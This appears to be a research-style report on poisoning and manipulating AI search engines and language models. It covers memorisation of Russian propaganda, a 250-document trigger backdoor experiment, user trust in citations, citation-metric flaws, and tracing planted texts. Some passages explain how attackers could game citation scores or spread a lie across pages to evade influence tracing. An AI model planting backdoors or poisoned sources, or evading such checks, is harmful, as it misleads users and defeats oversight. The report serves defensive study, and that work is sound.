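DFRLab therefore tested memorisation in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been trained as a chatbot. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued the text word for word.

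- The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a Doppelganger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.
- It also failed to reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms. Their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do, so the archive held empty pages. The model did reproduce a press release that these sites had carried in plain text.

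The test could not cover the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles appeared later. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore based on the RT article and the press release. For the Pravda network, DFRLab has shown only that the articles are in an archive that developers may use.

A model can memorise an article without repeating its claims to users. One that can recite RT's text about the laboratories may also have learned from hundreds of other texts that the story is false, and the developer's later training affects which version it gives. DFRLab didn't ask the model whether the claim was true. A better test would switch off web search and ask the same factual questions of two models that differed only in whether their training data included the propaganda.

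### What 250 documents did

DFRLab and Centrum.cz refer to an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Centrum.cz describes it as showing that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested something else.

The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

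The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's text (how unexpected its words are), and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

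The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

This undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting bad text. PoisonedRAG similarly found that the size of the collection hardly mattered in retrieval. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, where poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

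None of these experiments planted a false belief. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so that text does not teach the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about Ukraine's president competes with the other training text about him, and it has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger. More clean text on the subject could therefore make the attack harder, although it did not protect the models from the gibberish backdoor. An invented event that nobody else describes might be easier to plant, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

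The network's 40,000 archived pages tell many different stories and have no common trigger, so outnumbering the 250 documents does not show that the network has far more than it needs. Souly and colleagues also state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive developers' safety training before release. Their largest model was much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter Llama that DFRLab tested.

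### Removing a page after the damage

The operator of an AI search engine can stop a false page from influencing new answers by blocking the site or removing the page from the index. GDI tried this with Claude and a list of 191 sites. The search results contained at least one of those sites in 30 of 34 cases without the list and in one with it.

The answers themselves did not clearly improve. In one condition, 10 of 34 agreed with the disputed claim, and in the other 13 did, too small a difference to mean anything. Blocking a site does not fill a data void, and the same claim may be available elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia articles cited the network, so a system that blocked every site in the network could still take a claim from Wikipedia. NewsGuard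 pointed out that the operators also keep adding new domains.

Deleting a page has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. In its simplest form, each step of training changes the model's parameters *w* according to

*w*_new = *w*_old − η × ∇L

Here L measures how badly the model predicts a batch of training text, ∇L is the direction of change that would increase this error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After the step, the text has altered the parameters and the model no longer needs it. Its effect is mixed with those of billions of other texts, so a developer can't find the part that came from one article and subtract it.

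DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only fix is probably too strong, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The rate varied between models for reasons they could not explain, and they suggest only that such training may eventually remove a backdoor in some settings. A search system can also give the model correct sources when a question is asked, though the model may not use them. Developers can avoid the problem by filtering out propaganda before training, if they recognise it in time.

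## How readers judge an answer and its citations

The audits of the Pravda network counted false answers, but a planted claim does harm only when a reader accepts it. Researchers have studied this by asking people how much they trust an answer, recording whether they click on links or check sources, and testing whether they reach the right decision. These measures often give different results. Someone can report high trust in an answer without looking at its sources, or check it carefully and still reach the wrong decision.

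### Identical text under two labels

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment, run in March and April 2024, on how labels and design affect trust. Li and Aral preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each of the 4,927 US participants read answers to nine questions, five on disputed policies, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. The answers came from an early version of AI Overviews.

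Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group read the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another read the same text laid out as a featured snippet, the boxed extract Google sometimes shows above its ranked results, and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups read AI answers with something added.

After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into one trust score. They also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each version compared with the plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale.

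| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text labelled as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Confidence highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Other users' feedback added | +0.02 | +0.02 |

On average, people trusted the text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, but the difference of 0.04 points may be due to chance. The main analysis treated the 44,343 ratings as independent, although each participant gave nine of them. Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments at random 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. This happened in 27% of the reshuffles for trust but only 2.4% for willingness to share, so there is better evidence that people were less willing to share AI answers.

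The comparison is also weak evidence about ranked results, because a featured snippet is itself a single answer and neither group saw a list of competing links. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a label, not the effect of hiding the other sources.

People who often used AI search trusted it more than those who rarely or never did. In 2024, 32% of the participants had never used it. The gap may have shrunk as more people became familiar with AI answers, but frequent users may also have trusted such answers from the start.

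### References that lead nowhere

Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points. The effect is probably real, since chance alone produced one that large in 3% of the reshuffles. But it is small compared with the variation in ratings within the reference group, which was typically about 1.2 points even after Li and Aral adjusted for the question and the participant's background.

Li and Aral found no detectable difference in trust between answers whose links all worked and answers with one faulty link. For seven of the nine questions, they prepared a second version of the answer with one faulty link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a faulty link (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to +0.01). Even on the first question, where participants spent the most time, a faulty link did not noticeably reduce trust.

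Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so their result does not show how people would react if every reference failed. A planted page also differs from a broken link because the link works and the page supports the claim. An attacker can exploit the finding that references raise trust even if readers do not notice what they link to.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a similar effect when people asked their own questions. In March 2024, 303 participants each typed ten questions into a website, where GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of those shown citations saw links to relevant pages, and others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

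GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the website then searched Google for pages that matched it, so the relevant pages were not the sources of the answers. Readers saw only a small numeral for each page and had to hold the mouse over it to see the web address.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust in an answer was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. A planted page may therefore give an answer most of this extra credibility even if it is the only source cited.

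The abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none. Random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which leaves

0.39 − 0.27 ≈ 0.13

before rounding the inputs. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.2, so random citations may have had no effect at all.

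The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain, because people saw the web address for fewer than one in ten answers. If 10% of readers noticed a random link and nobody else reacted, those readers would have to lower their ratings by 2.7 points to produce an average drop of 0.27. But when people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, only about half a point below the average for all answers with random citations. Some of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the participants in the two groups.

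### Lower trust among people who checked

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant held the mouse over its numeral. Participants checked at least one citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. This included 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 who saw one. Part of this difference may be accidental, because a moving mouse is more likely to cross one of five numerals than a single one.

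People who checked reported lower trust. The abstract calls this a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which suggests that the checking caused it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the citations. Each participant decided whether to check, and there are at least three ways to explain the result:

- Seeing the web address made the reader trust the answer less.
- The reader already doubted the answer and checked it for that reason.
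- The answer was weak, which both lowered its rating and prompted a check.

Ding and colleagues' own theory favours the explanation that low trust leads people to check. They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring, so a customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair.

A made-up example shows how large a gap can appear even if checking changes nobody's mind. Suppose sceptical readers rate 200 answers at 6 and check 30% of them, while trusting readers rate 800 answers at 8.5 and check 5%. The average ratings are then

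checked: (60 × 6 + 40 × 8.5) / 100 = 7.0

unchecked: (140 × 6 + 760 × 8.5) / 900 ≈ 8.1

The checked answers score 1.1 points lower only because sceptical readers did more of the checking.

Ding and colleagues also looked at how people rated the next few answers after checking a citation. Those ratings should have fallen if discovering a random citation had damaged trust in the chatbot, but the researchers found no significant change. This doesn't rule out an effect on the rating of the answer that was checked. Researchers could measure that by requiring participants to open the sources of some randomly chosen answers before rating them.

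### How seldom people open the sources

Mitra and colleagues expected few users to click through to the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) supports this with the browsing records of 900 US adults. The records covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

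The fall from 15% to 8% is about 47%, but the summaries may not have caused all of it. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and a person with a simple question might click on little anyway. Agarwal and Sen's randomised field experiment, which found a 38% fall, is better evidence of cause. Muscat reported in *STUDY* (2025) that Google responded to Pew by saying AI summaries create new opportunities for people to connect with websites. That could be true of total visits to websites even if each search leads to fewer clicks.

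If 100 people see a planted claim in an AI Overview and behave like Pew's participants, about one will open a cited source. AI Overviews cite about nine pages on average, so that person may not open the one the claim came from.

A low number of clicks on citations does not prove that readers believe the answer, since some readers may have been only mildly curious and others may have distrusted it and given up. Those who click may also have reasons other than checking the answer, such as buying something or reading more.

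Li and Aral report that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, by about 0.1 clicks per point of trust, and spent less time on the answers. The click counts don't measure how often people opened sources, because they include every click on the page, even those used to answer the rating questions, and the plain AI answers had no links.

Adding references produced 0.33 more clicks per answer and 5.9 more seconds on the page. Even if every extra click went to a reference, that would be only about one reference click for every three answers. The difference also faded as people worked through the nine questions, so a reader who checks the first AI answer may not check later ones.

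### Decisions with a list of links and with an AI answer

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people end up misinformed, which none of these measures shows. In spring 2023, 90 participants imagined running a delivery business and chose between two SUVs in each of five tasks. The correct choice was the SUV with more cargo space for its length.

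Spatharioti and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use either a conventional search engine built on Bing or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in plain text without links. The GPT-3.5 tool's answers to the first four tasks were mostly right. For the last task, the researchers chose the Toyota 4Runner because the model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This error reversed the result of the vehicle comparison.

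| | Conventional search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct decisions, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct decisions, last task | 93% | 47% |

When the AI answers were reliable, people saved about half their time and chose at least as well. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users likewise visited fewer websites than Google users when choosing between several options, and their choices were no worse.

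In the last task, the 47% of AI tool users who chose correctly (24 of 51) had all received correct information from the tool. The other 27 received incorrect information, and none of them spotted the error, so all of them chose wrongly. None of the 27 queried the tool again after an incorrect answer. Most of those who made one query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who reworded it or asked for one measurement at a time tended to get the right figures.

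All 27 readers followed the error, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of such readers who would do so is about 87% to 100%. This result applies only to one plausible mistake about one car. Readers might be more suspicious of a claim that sounded odder, like the hot-dog ranking.

These participants also rated the AI tool as no less reliable than the search engine, even though it had just given many of them false information. They found it much more pleasant to use (4.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for the search engine). High user ratings are therefore poor evidence that an AI search engine has resisted manipulation.

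Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how often the answers are wrong. Over 100 decisions like these, the AI tool would save about three hours. If five of the 100 resembled the last task, users of the tool would make about two more wrong decisions than users of conventional search (5 × 0.46 ≈ 2.3). That trade-off may be worthwhile for someone choosing a star lamp projector, but it is much less attractive for someone asking which medicine to take.

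### Deliberately wrong answers with web search at hand

Spatharioti and colleagues' AI group had no links or ordinary search results to check answers against, but participants in Yazan and colleagues' study had both. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each answer included working links, and a button below it opened Google's results. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

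Each person saw three correct answers and three incorrect ones, assigned at random. The researchers prepared the incorrect answers in advance. One named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person, when the correct answer at the time was Suriname. The researchers planted no false pages, so the study tested manipulated answers rather than retrieval poisoning.

For all six questions, 82 people (41%) consulted at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 (32%) never did. People were no more likely to consult one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so its errors did not seem obvious to them. The experiment encouraged more checking than ordinary life does, because the questions were unusually difficult, the search button was always there and participants earned a small sum per question.

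The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Even people who checked carefully did so mainly by searching for themselves. They may find sources that contradict a planted page this way, but they may never see how weak the cited page is.

Checking didn't clearly lead to better answers. The number of ordinary web pages people visited was unrelated to whether they chose correctly. Across all questions, people who used more AI pages, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, were slightly more accurate. But when Yazan and colleagues looked only at cases where the embedded chatbot was wrong, neither kind of page was significantly associated with accuracy. The same sources may mislead both the first AI system and a second one used to check it.

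One reason ordinary search helped so little may be the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them about subjects on which search results conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in those results as the chatbot's false answer. Someone who searched the web could therefore easily find the same error and take it as confirmation. An attacker who fills a data void with several planted pages would deliberately create a similar situation.

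People also chose how much to search, and they may have searched more when they found a question hard, so the lack of an association doesn't prove that checking is useless. Earlier experiments that Yazan and colleagues cite had mixed results. Kim and colleagues found that web search made people less likely to agree blindly with a chatbot on medical questions and improved their accuracy, though people with access to AI still did worse overall than those without it. Aslett and colleagues found that searching for information about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

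### Trust that helps and harms

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Since half the answers were correct, these effects largely cancelled out. Making readers more suspicious of AI answers in general would therefore lead them to reject more true answers as well as more false ones.

People who reported knowing more about AI were more likely to choose correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and were not significantly less likely to do so when it was right.

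More trusting participants were also much less likely to look at other sources. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check, but they measured trust after the six questions. By then, people who had checked might have found that the chatbot was often wrong and lowered their trust. As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, we can't tell from the association which came first. Measuring trust before the experiment would have been more convincing.

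Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its manner was warm. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave half the participants a warm version, which added emojis, praise for the question and a friendly offer to continue. In their statistical model, an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong had about a 53% chance of agreeing with the warm version and a 35% chance with the neutral one.

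This estimate is quite uncertain, and the warm version did not significantly reduce the share of correct answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's false answer could still choose another wrong one. The researchers also found no sign that warmth changed how often people checked. A neutral tone might make readers somewhat less willing to accept a false answer, but on this evidence it wouldn't lead more of them to the correct one.

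### Confidence highlighting and other warnings

Spatharioti and colleagues tried to help readers notice errors by colouring the measurements in an answer according to the model's confidence. They took as confidence the probability *p* that the model had given to a measurement's main token when writing the answer:

*p* > 0.5: green

*p* ≤ 0.5: red

For a cargo space of 47.2 cubic feet, for example, they used the probability of "47".

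In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3 to compare SUVs in three tasks. One group saw no colours, another saw both green and red, and a third saw only red. The tool's answers to the first two tasks were usually right, but its first answer to the third task was usually wrong. In that answer, the groups that saw colours saw the doubtful measurements in red.

| Highlighting | Correct decisions, third task |
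|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Green and red | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both versions of the colour highlighting at least doubled the share of correct decisions, and accuracy on the easy tasks stayed high. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who saw highlighting and asked for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 made a meaningful follow-up query in the second task and 15 of 31 did so in the third. They took somewhat longer, mostly where the answer was wrong.

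Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle. The experiment also made the warnings unusually useful. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so a red number was a good sign of an error, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. On the open web, a model may be confident when it is wrong, and a second query may return the same false page.

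Li and Aral's highlighting experiment measured trust instead of decisions. They coloured statements by hand, using green for those with valid references and orange for those that conflicted with other evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If participants saw the two versions equally often, the average fall of 0.16 points splits roughly as follows:

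both colours: −0.16 + 0.34/2 ≈ +0.01

orange only: −0.16 − 0.34/2 ≈ −0.33

By this estimate, orange highlighting alone caused nearly all of the fall in trust. That fits poorly with the abstract's claim that highlighting makes people less willing to trust AI answers whether the model's confidence is high or low.

Lower trust could be an improvement if readers specifically doubted the disputed statements. But participants rated only the answer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could separate its true statements from its doubtful ones. They also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one, so some may have relied on the colours instead of reading closely. By contrast, in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, people made better decisions, with no significant change in how reliable they considered the tool.

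A general explanation affected trust much less than highlighting did. Li and Aral showed one group a text based on Google's account of AI search, including the warning that it can misrepresent facts, and average trust hardly changed (−0.01). The text also praised the safeguards against errors, which may have offset the warning. Feedback from other users had a clearer effect. Trust was 0.21 points lower when readers were told that few people had found such information helpful than when they were told that most had. The percentages were random, so readers were responding to numbers that carried no information about the answer. An attacker who could submit fake feedback might exploit this.

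Confidence highlighting has a more basic weakness against planted text, because the colour reflects the probability the model assigns to each token, not whether the source is honest. If a retrieved page gives a false support phone number, a model that copies it may assign each digit a high probability because the number is in its input, and the highlighting would then show the scammer's number in green.

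## Source attribution as a defence

Source attribution links the statements in an answer to their sources, so that readers and investigators can check them. For example, a link beside a false support number can show where the number came from, which confidence colours cannot. However, even an accurate link may lead to a page that an attacker planted.

### Four questions about a link

Suppose an answer about star lamp projectors states that one brand's rivals overheat and links to a page that an attacker wrote for this purpose.

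| Question | How to check | The planted page |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the sentence with the page | Yes |
| Did it influence the answer? | Remove the page and run the model again | Yes |
| Is it reliable and independent of the other sources? | Find out who wrote it and where the information came from | No |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the reader's purpose. It argues that the usual display of links often shows only whether the source exists. A page that supports a sentence may not have influenced it, because the model may have taken the sentence from somewhere else. One person can also write several pages that agree, as in SearchGEO's fabricated agreement, so the sources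 may not be independent.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the usual measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

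Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in early 2023, and human annotators checked the answers against the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Precision was lower where annotators found the answers more helpful (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspected that some systems copied from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the text less relevant to the question.

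Now take an answer about projectors with five sentences and six citations. The citations fully support four of the sentences, and five of the six citations support their sentence:

recall = 4/5 = 80%

precision = 5/6 ≈ 83%

An attacker then gets the claim about overheating into the answer as a sixth sentence, with one citation to the planted page. The page does contain the claim, so the scores become

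recall = 5/6 ≈ 83%

precision = 6/7 ≈ 86%

The answer is worse, but both scores have risen. This always happens when a score is below 100%, because adding 1 to both *a* and *b* in a fraction *a*/*b* changes it by

(*a* + 1)/(*b* + 1) − *a*/*b* = (*b* − *a*) / (*b*(*b* + 1))

which is positive whenever *a* is smaller than *b*. An answer copied entirely from the planted page, with a citation after every sentence, would score 100% on both measures. Liu and colleagues designed the measures to test whether readers can verify an answer, and they do this well. But a developer who improves only these scores gets a system that repeats its sources faithfully, including the planted ones.

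### What recent audits found

Some systems still cite pages that don't exist. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied answers to questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025, and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two. All except Perplexity had produced plausible links to pages that did not exist.

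The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may partly explain Gemini's result. Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published, and 42% of its answers had no direct link.

Medical answers also often lacked support from their cited sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs on 800 questions with an automated checker called SourceCheckup. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

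Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited AI search engines and deep-research agents with 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. They recorded which sources each statement cited and had an LLM judge which of the listed sources supported it. A statement counted as unsupported if none of the listed sources, cited or not, supported it. Their citation accuracy is close to Liu and colleagues' precision.

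| System, August 2025 | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. The LLM judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62 on 100 checks), and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. The averages in Perplexity's row are also hard to reconcile. They imply about 3.5 accurate citations per report but only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the researchers' LLM classed as irrelevant.

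Two audits of AI Overviews in 2026 also found very different rates of support. Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported, including the 4.1% of all claims that the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with. *Does the Citation Matter?* checked AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, whereas the health questions averaged about 44 words. The two teams also used different automatic checkers.

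AI Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk health questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

The health audit also compared the answers with criteria that physicians had written for each question. The answers' accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them. Errors by the automatic graders could have hidden a weak relationship, but one would expect this result if many of the pages are wrong or incomplete. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims.

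Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured both problems in the same citations. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert advice, and put them to ten models with web search. GPT-4o mini then judged 761,495 citations on three points:

- whether the answer reflected the source faithfully
- whether this kind of source was suitable for the subject
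- whether the source's purpose fitted the question (an advertisement would fit a factual question poorly)

Answers misrepresented the source in 30.6% of citations, and 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The 19.8% of citations that failed only on suitability are the most useful for a study of poisoning, because an audit that checked only whether sources supported the answers would have passed them all.

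The models with the most faithful citations did not choose the most suitable sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable ones. A developer who chose a model for its citation accuracy could therefore get one that relies more often on pages that outsiders can easily publish.

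Suitability is only a rough guide to truth, because Seo and colleagues judged sources by type of publication. Under their criteria, a false page on an official site counts as suitable even though an accurate medical blog does not. They could read only 58.3% of the cited pages, and most of the pages they couldn't read were on forums and question-and-answer sites, so the real share of unsuitable sources may be higher.

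Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that about 16% of the sources cited in answers to 712 queries on politics, health and the environment appeared to be AI-generated. The estimate depends on an automatic detector, and AI-generated text isn't necessarily false or deceptive.

### Citing a page the model did not use

A model can also write its answer first and then cite any passage that looks similar enough, which is called post-rationalization. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the cited document. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were not faithful.

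Newer systems also produce unfaithful citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful, and the extra training did not reduce the rate.

An attacker could benefit from an incorrect citation without planning to. If a model takes a false claim from a planted page but cites a reputable page on the same subject, the reader sees a trustworthy name. An investigator who relies on the citation may then remove the wrong page and find that the false claim comes back.

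A planted page can influence an answer without appearing in it, as in Nestaas and colleagues' test with invented newspapers. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

### Tracing a claim by removing texts

The operator of a RAG system can test influence directly by changing what the model receives. Let *p*(*S*) be the probability that the model makes the disputed claim when it receives the set of texts *S*. The influence of another text *d* is then

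*I*(*d*, *S*) = *p*(*S* with *d*) − *p*(*S*)

The simplest method removes one text at a time, but it fails when two texts support the same false claim. Suppose the model receives planted texts A and B along with the magazine test of projectors. It makes the false claim with probability 0.8 if it has at least one planted text, and never otherwise. Removing either planted text leaves the other, so the probability stays at 0.8 and both texts look harmless.

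A better method tries different combinations of the other texts and averages the results:

| Other texts present | *p* without A | *p* with A | Influence of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Magazine test | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B and magazine test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A and B each have an average influence of 0.4, and the magazine test has an average of 0, so the investigator now knows to examine A and B.

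Each combination requires running the model again. There are 2^*k* combinations of *k* texts, or 32 for five texts and over a million for 20, so in practice an investigator would have to test a sample. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes several tools for this work. ContextCite links parts of the model's input to the statements they support. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search for the documents responsible for a wrong answer, and AttnTrace reduces the computation needed by using the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much it draws on each part of its input.

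After a complaint, an operator could use such a tool to find the responsible text, see who added it and when, and check that person's other contributions. The operator could also look for other answers that used the same text. In the Munich case, tracing might have exposed the mix-up between the companies. But tracing works only if the operator has saved exactly what the model received, since a second search may return different pages. Outsiders usually see only the displayed links, so they can't run the test.

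High influence does not prove that a text is malicious. A company's genuine support page should strongly influence the support number in the answer, especially if no other page gives it. Tran and colleagues also describe filters that automatically remove texts with unusually high influence, but these could remove the only good source on a neglected subject.

An attacker who knew about the tracing could spread the lie more widely. In the example above, if any one of *n* planted texts is enough to produce the false claim, the average influence of each is

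0.8 × (1/2)^(*n*−1)

This falls from 0.4 with two planted texts to 0.05 with five. Removing all five at once would still expose them, but the investigator would first have to suspect that they were connected. An attacker could also get the claim onto Wikipedia or into a newspaper, and the tracing would then end at an honest publisher. These weaknesses follow from how the method works, and only tests against attackers who adapt would show how much they matter. Tran and colleagues consider tracing to be still largely a diagnostic tool. It does not protect people who read the false answer before anyone complained.

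### Publisher identity and signed content

To judge whether a source is reliable, a system needs information that the page's author can't easily make up. Chang and colleagues' invented endorsements misled GPT-4o because they were part of the text it was judging. Quality checklists can have the same weakness. The scoring program in *Does the Citation Matter?* looked for references, dates, funding disclosures and the author's credentials, all of which a forger can add. It also gave credit for government and academic publishers, whose identity is harder to fake.

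An AI search engine could show the kind of publisher beside each claim, for example "manufacturer" or "forum comment". A shopper who reads that one brand's lamps overheat would then know that the claim came from a competitor, as she might have noticed in ranked results. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained in the EBU study that assistants often presented social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that their credibility differed. Publisher labels fail when an attacker breaks into a respected site or buys an expired domain with a good reputation.

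Digital signatures offer stronger evidence of origin. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of an article. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the article and that nobody has changed it since. Copying a newspaper's design would not let the operators of the Doppelganger sites sign new articles with its key. A company could also detect changes to a signed manual in its collection.

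However, a signature does not make a statement true. Germain could have signed his hot-dog article, and the signature would have correctly identified him as the author. A missing signature is also weak evidence of fraud while many honest publishers don't sign their pages.

### Ratings and single-source labels

Reliability ratings are meant to assess a publisher's record. In the EBU study, the Czech broadcaster ČRo found that ChatGPT and Copilot had both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Checking sources against a rating list could have excluded it. Tran and colleagues mention RAGRank, a system that factors such signals of authority into which texts it retrieves.

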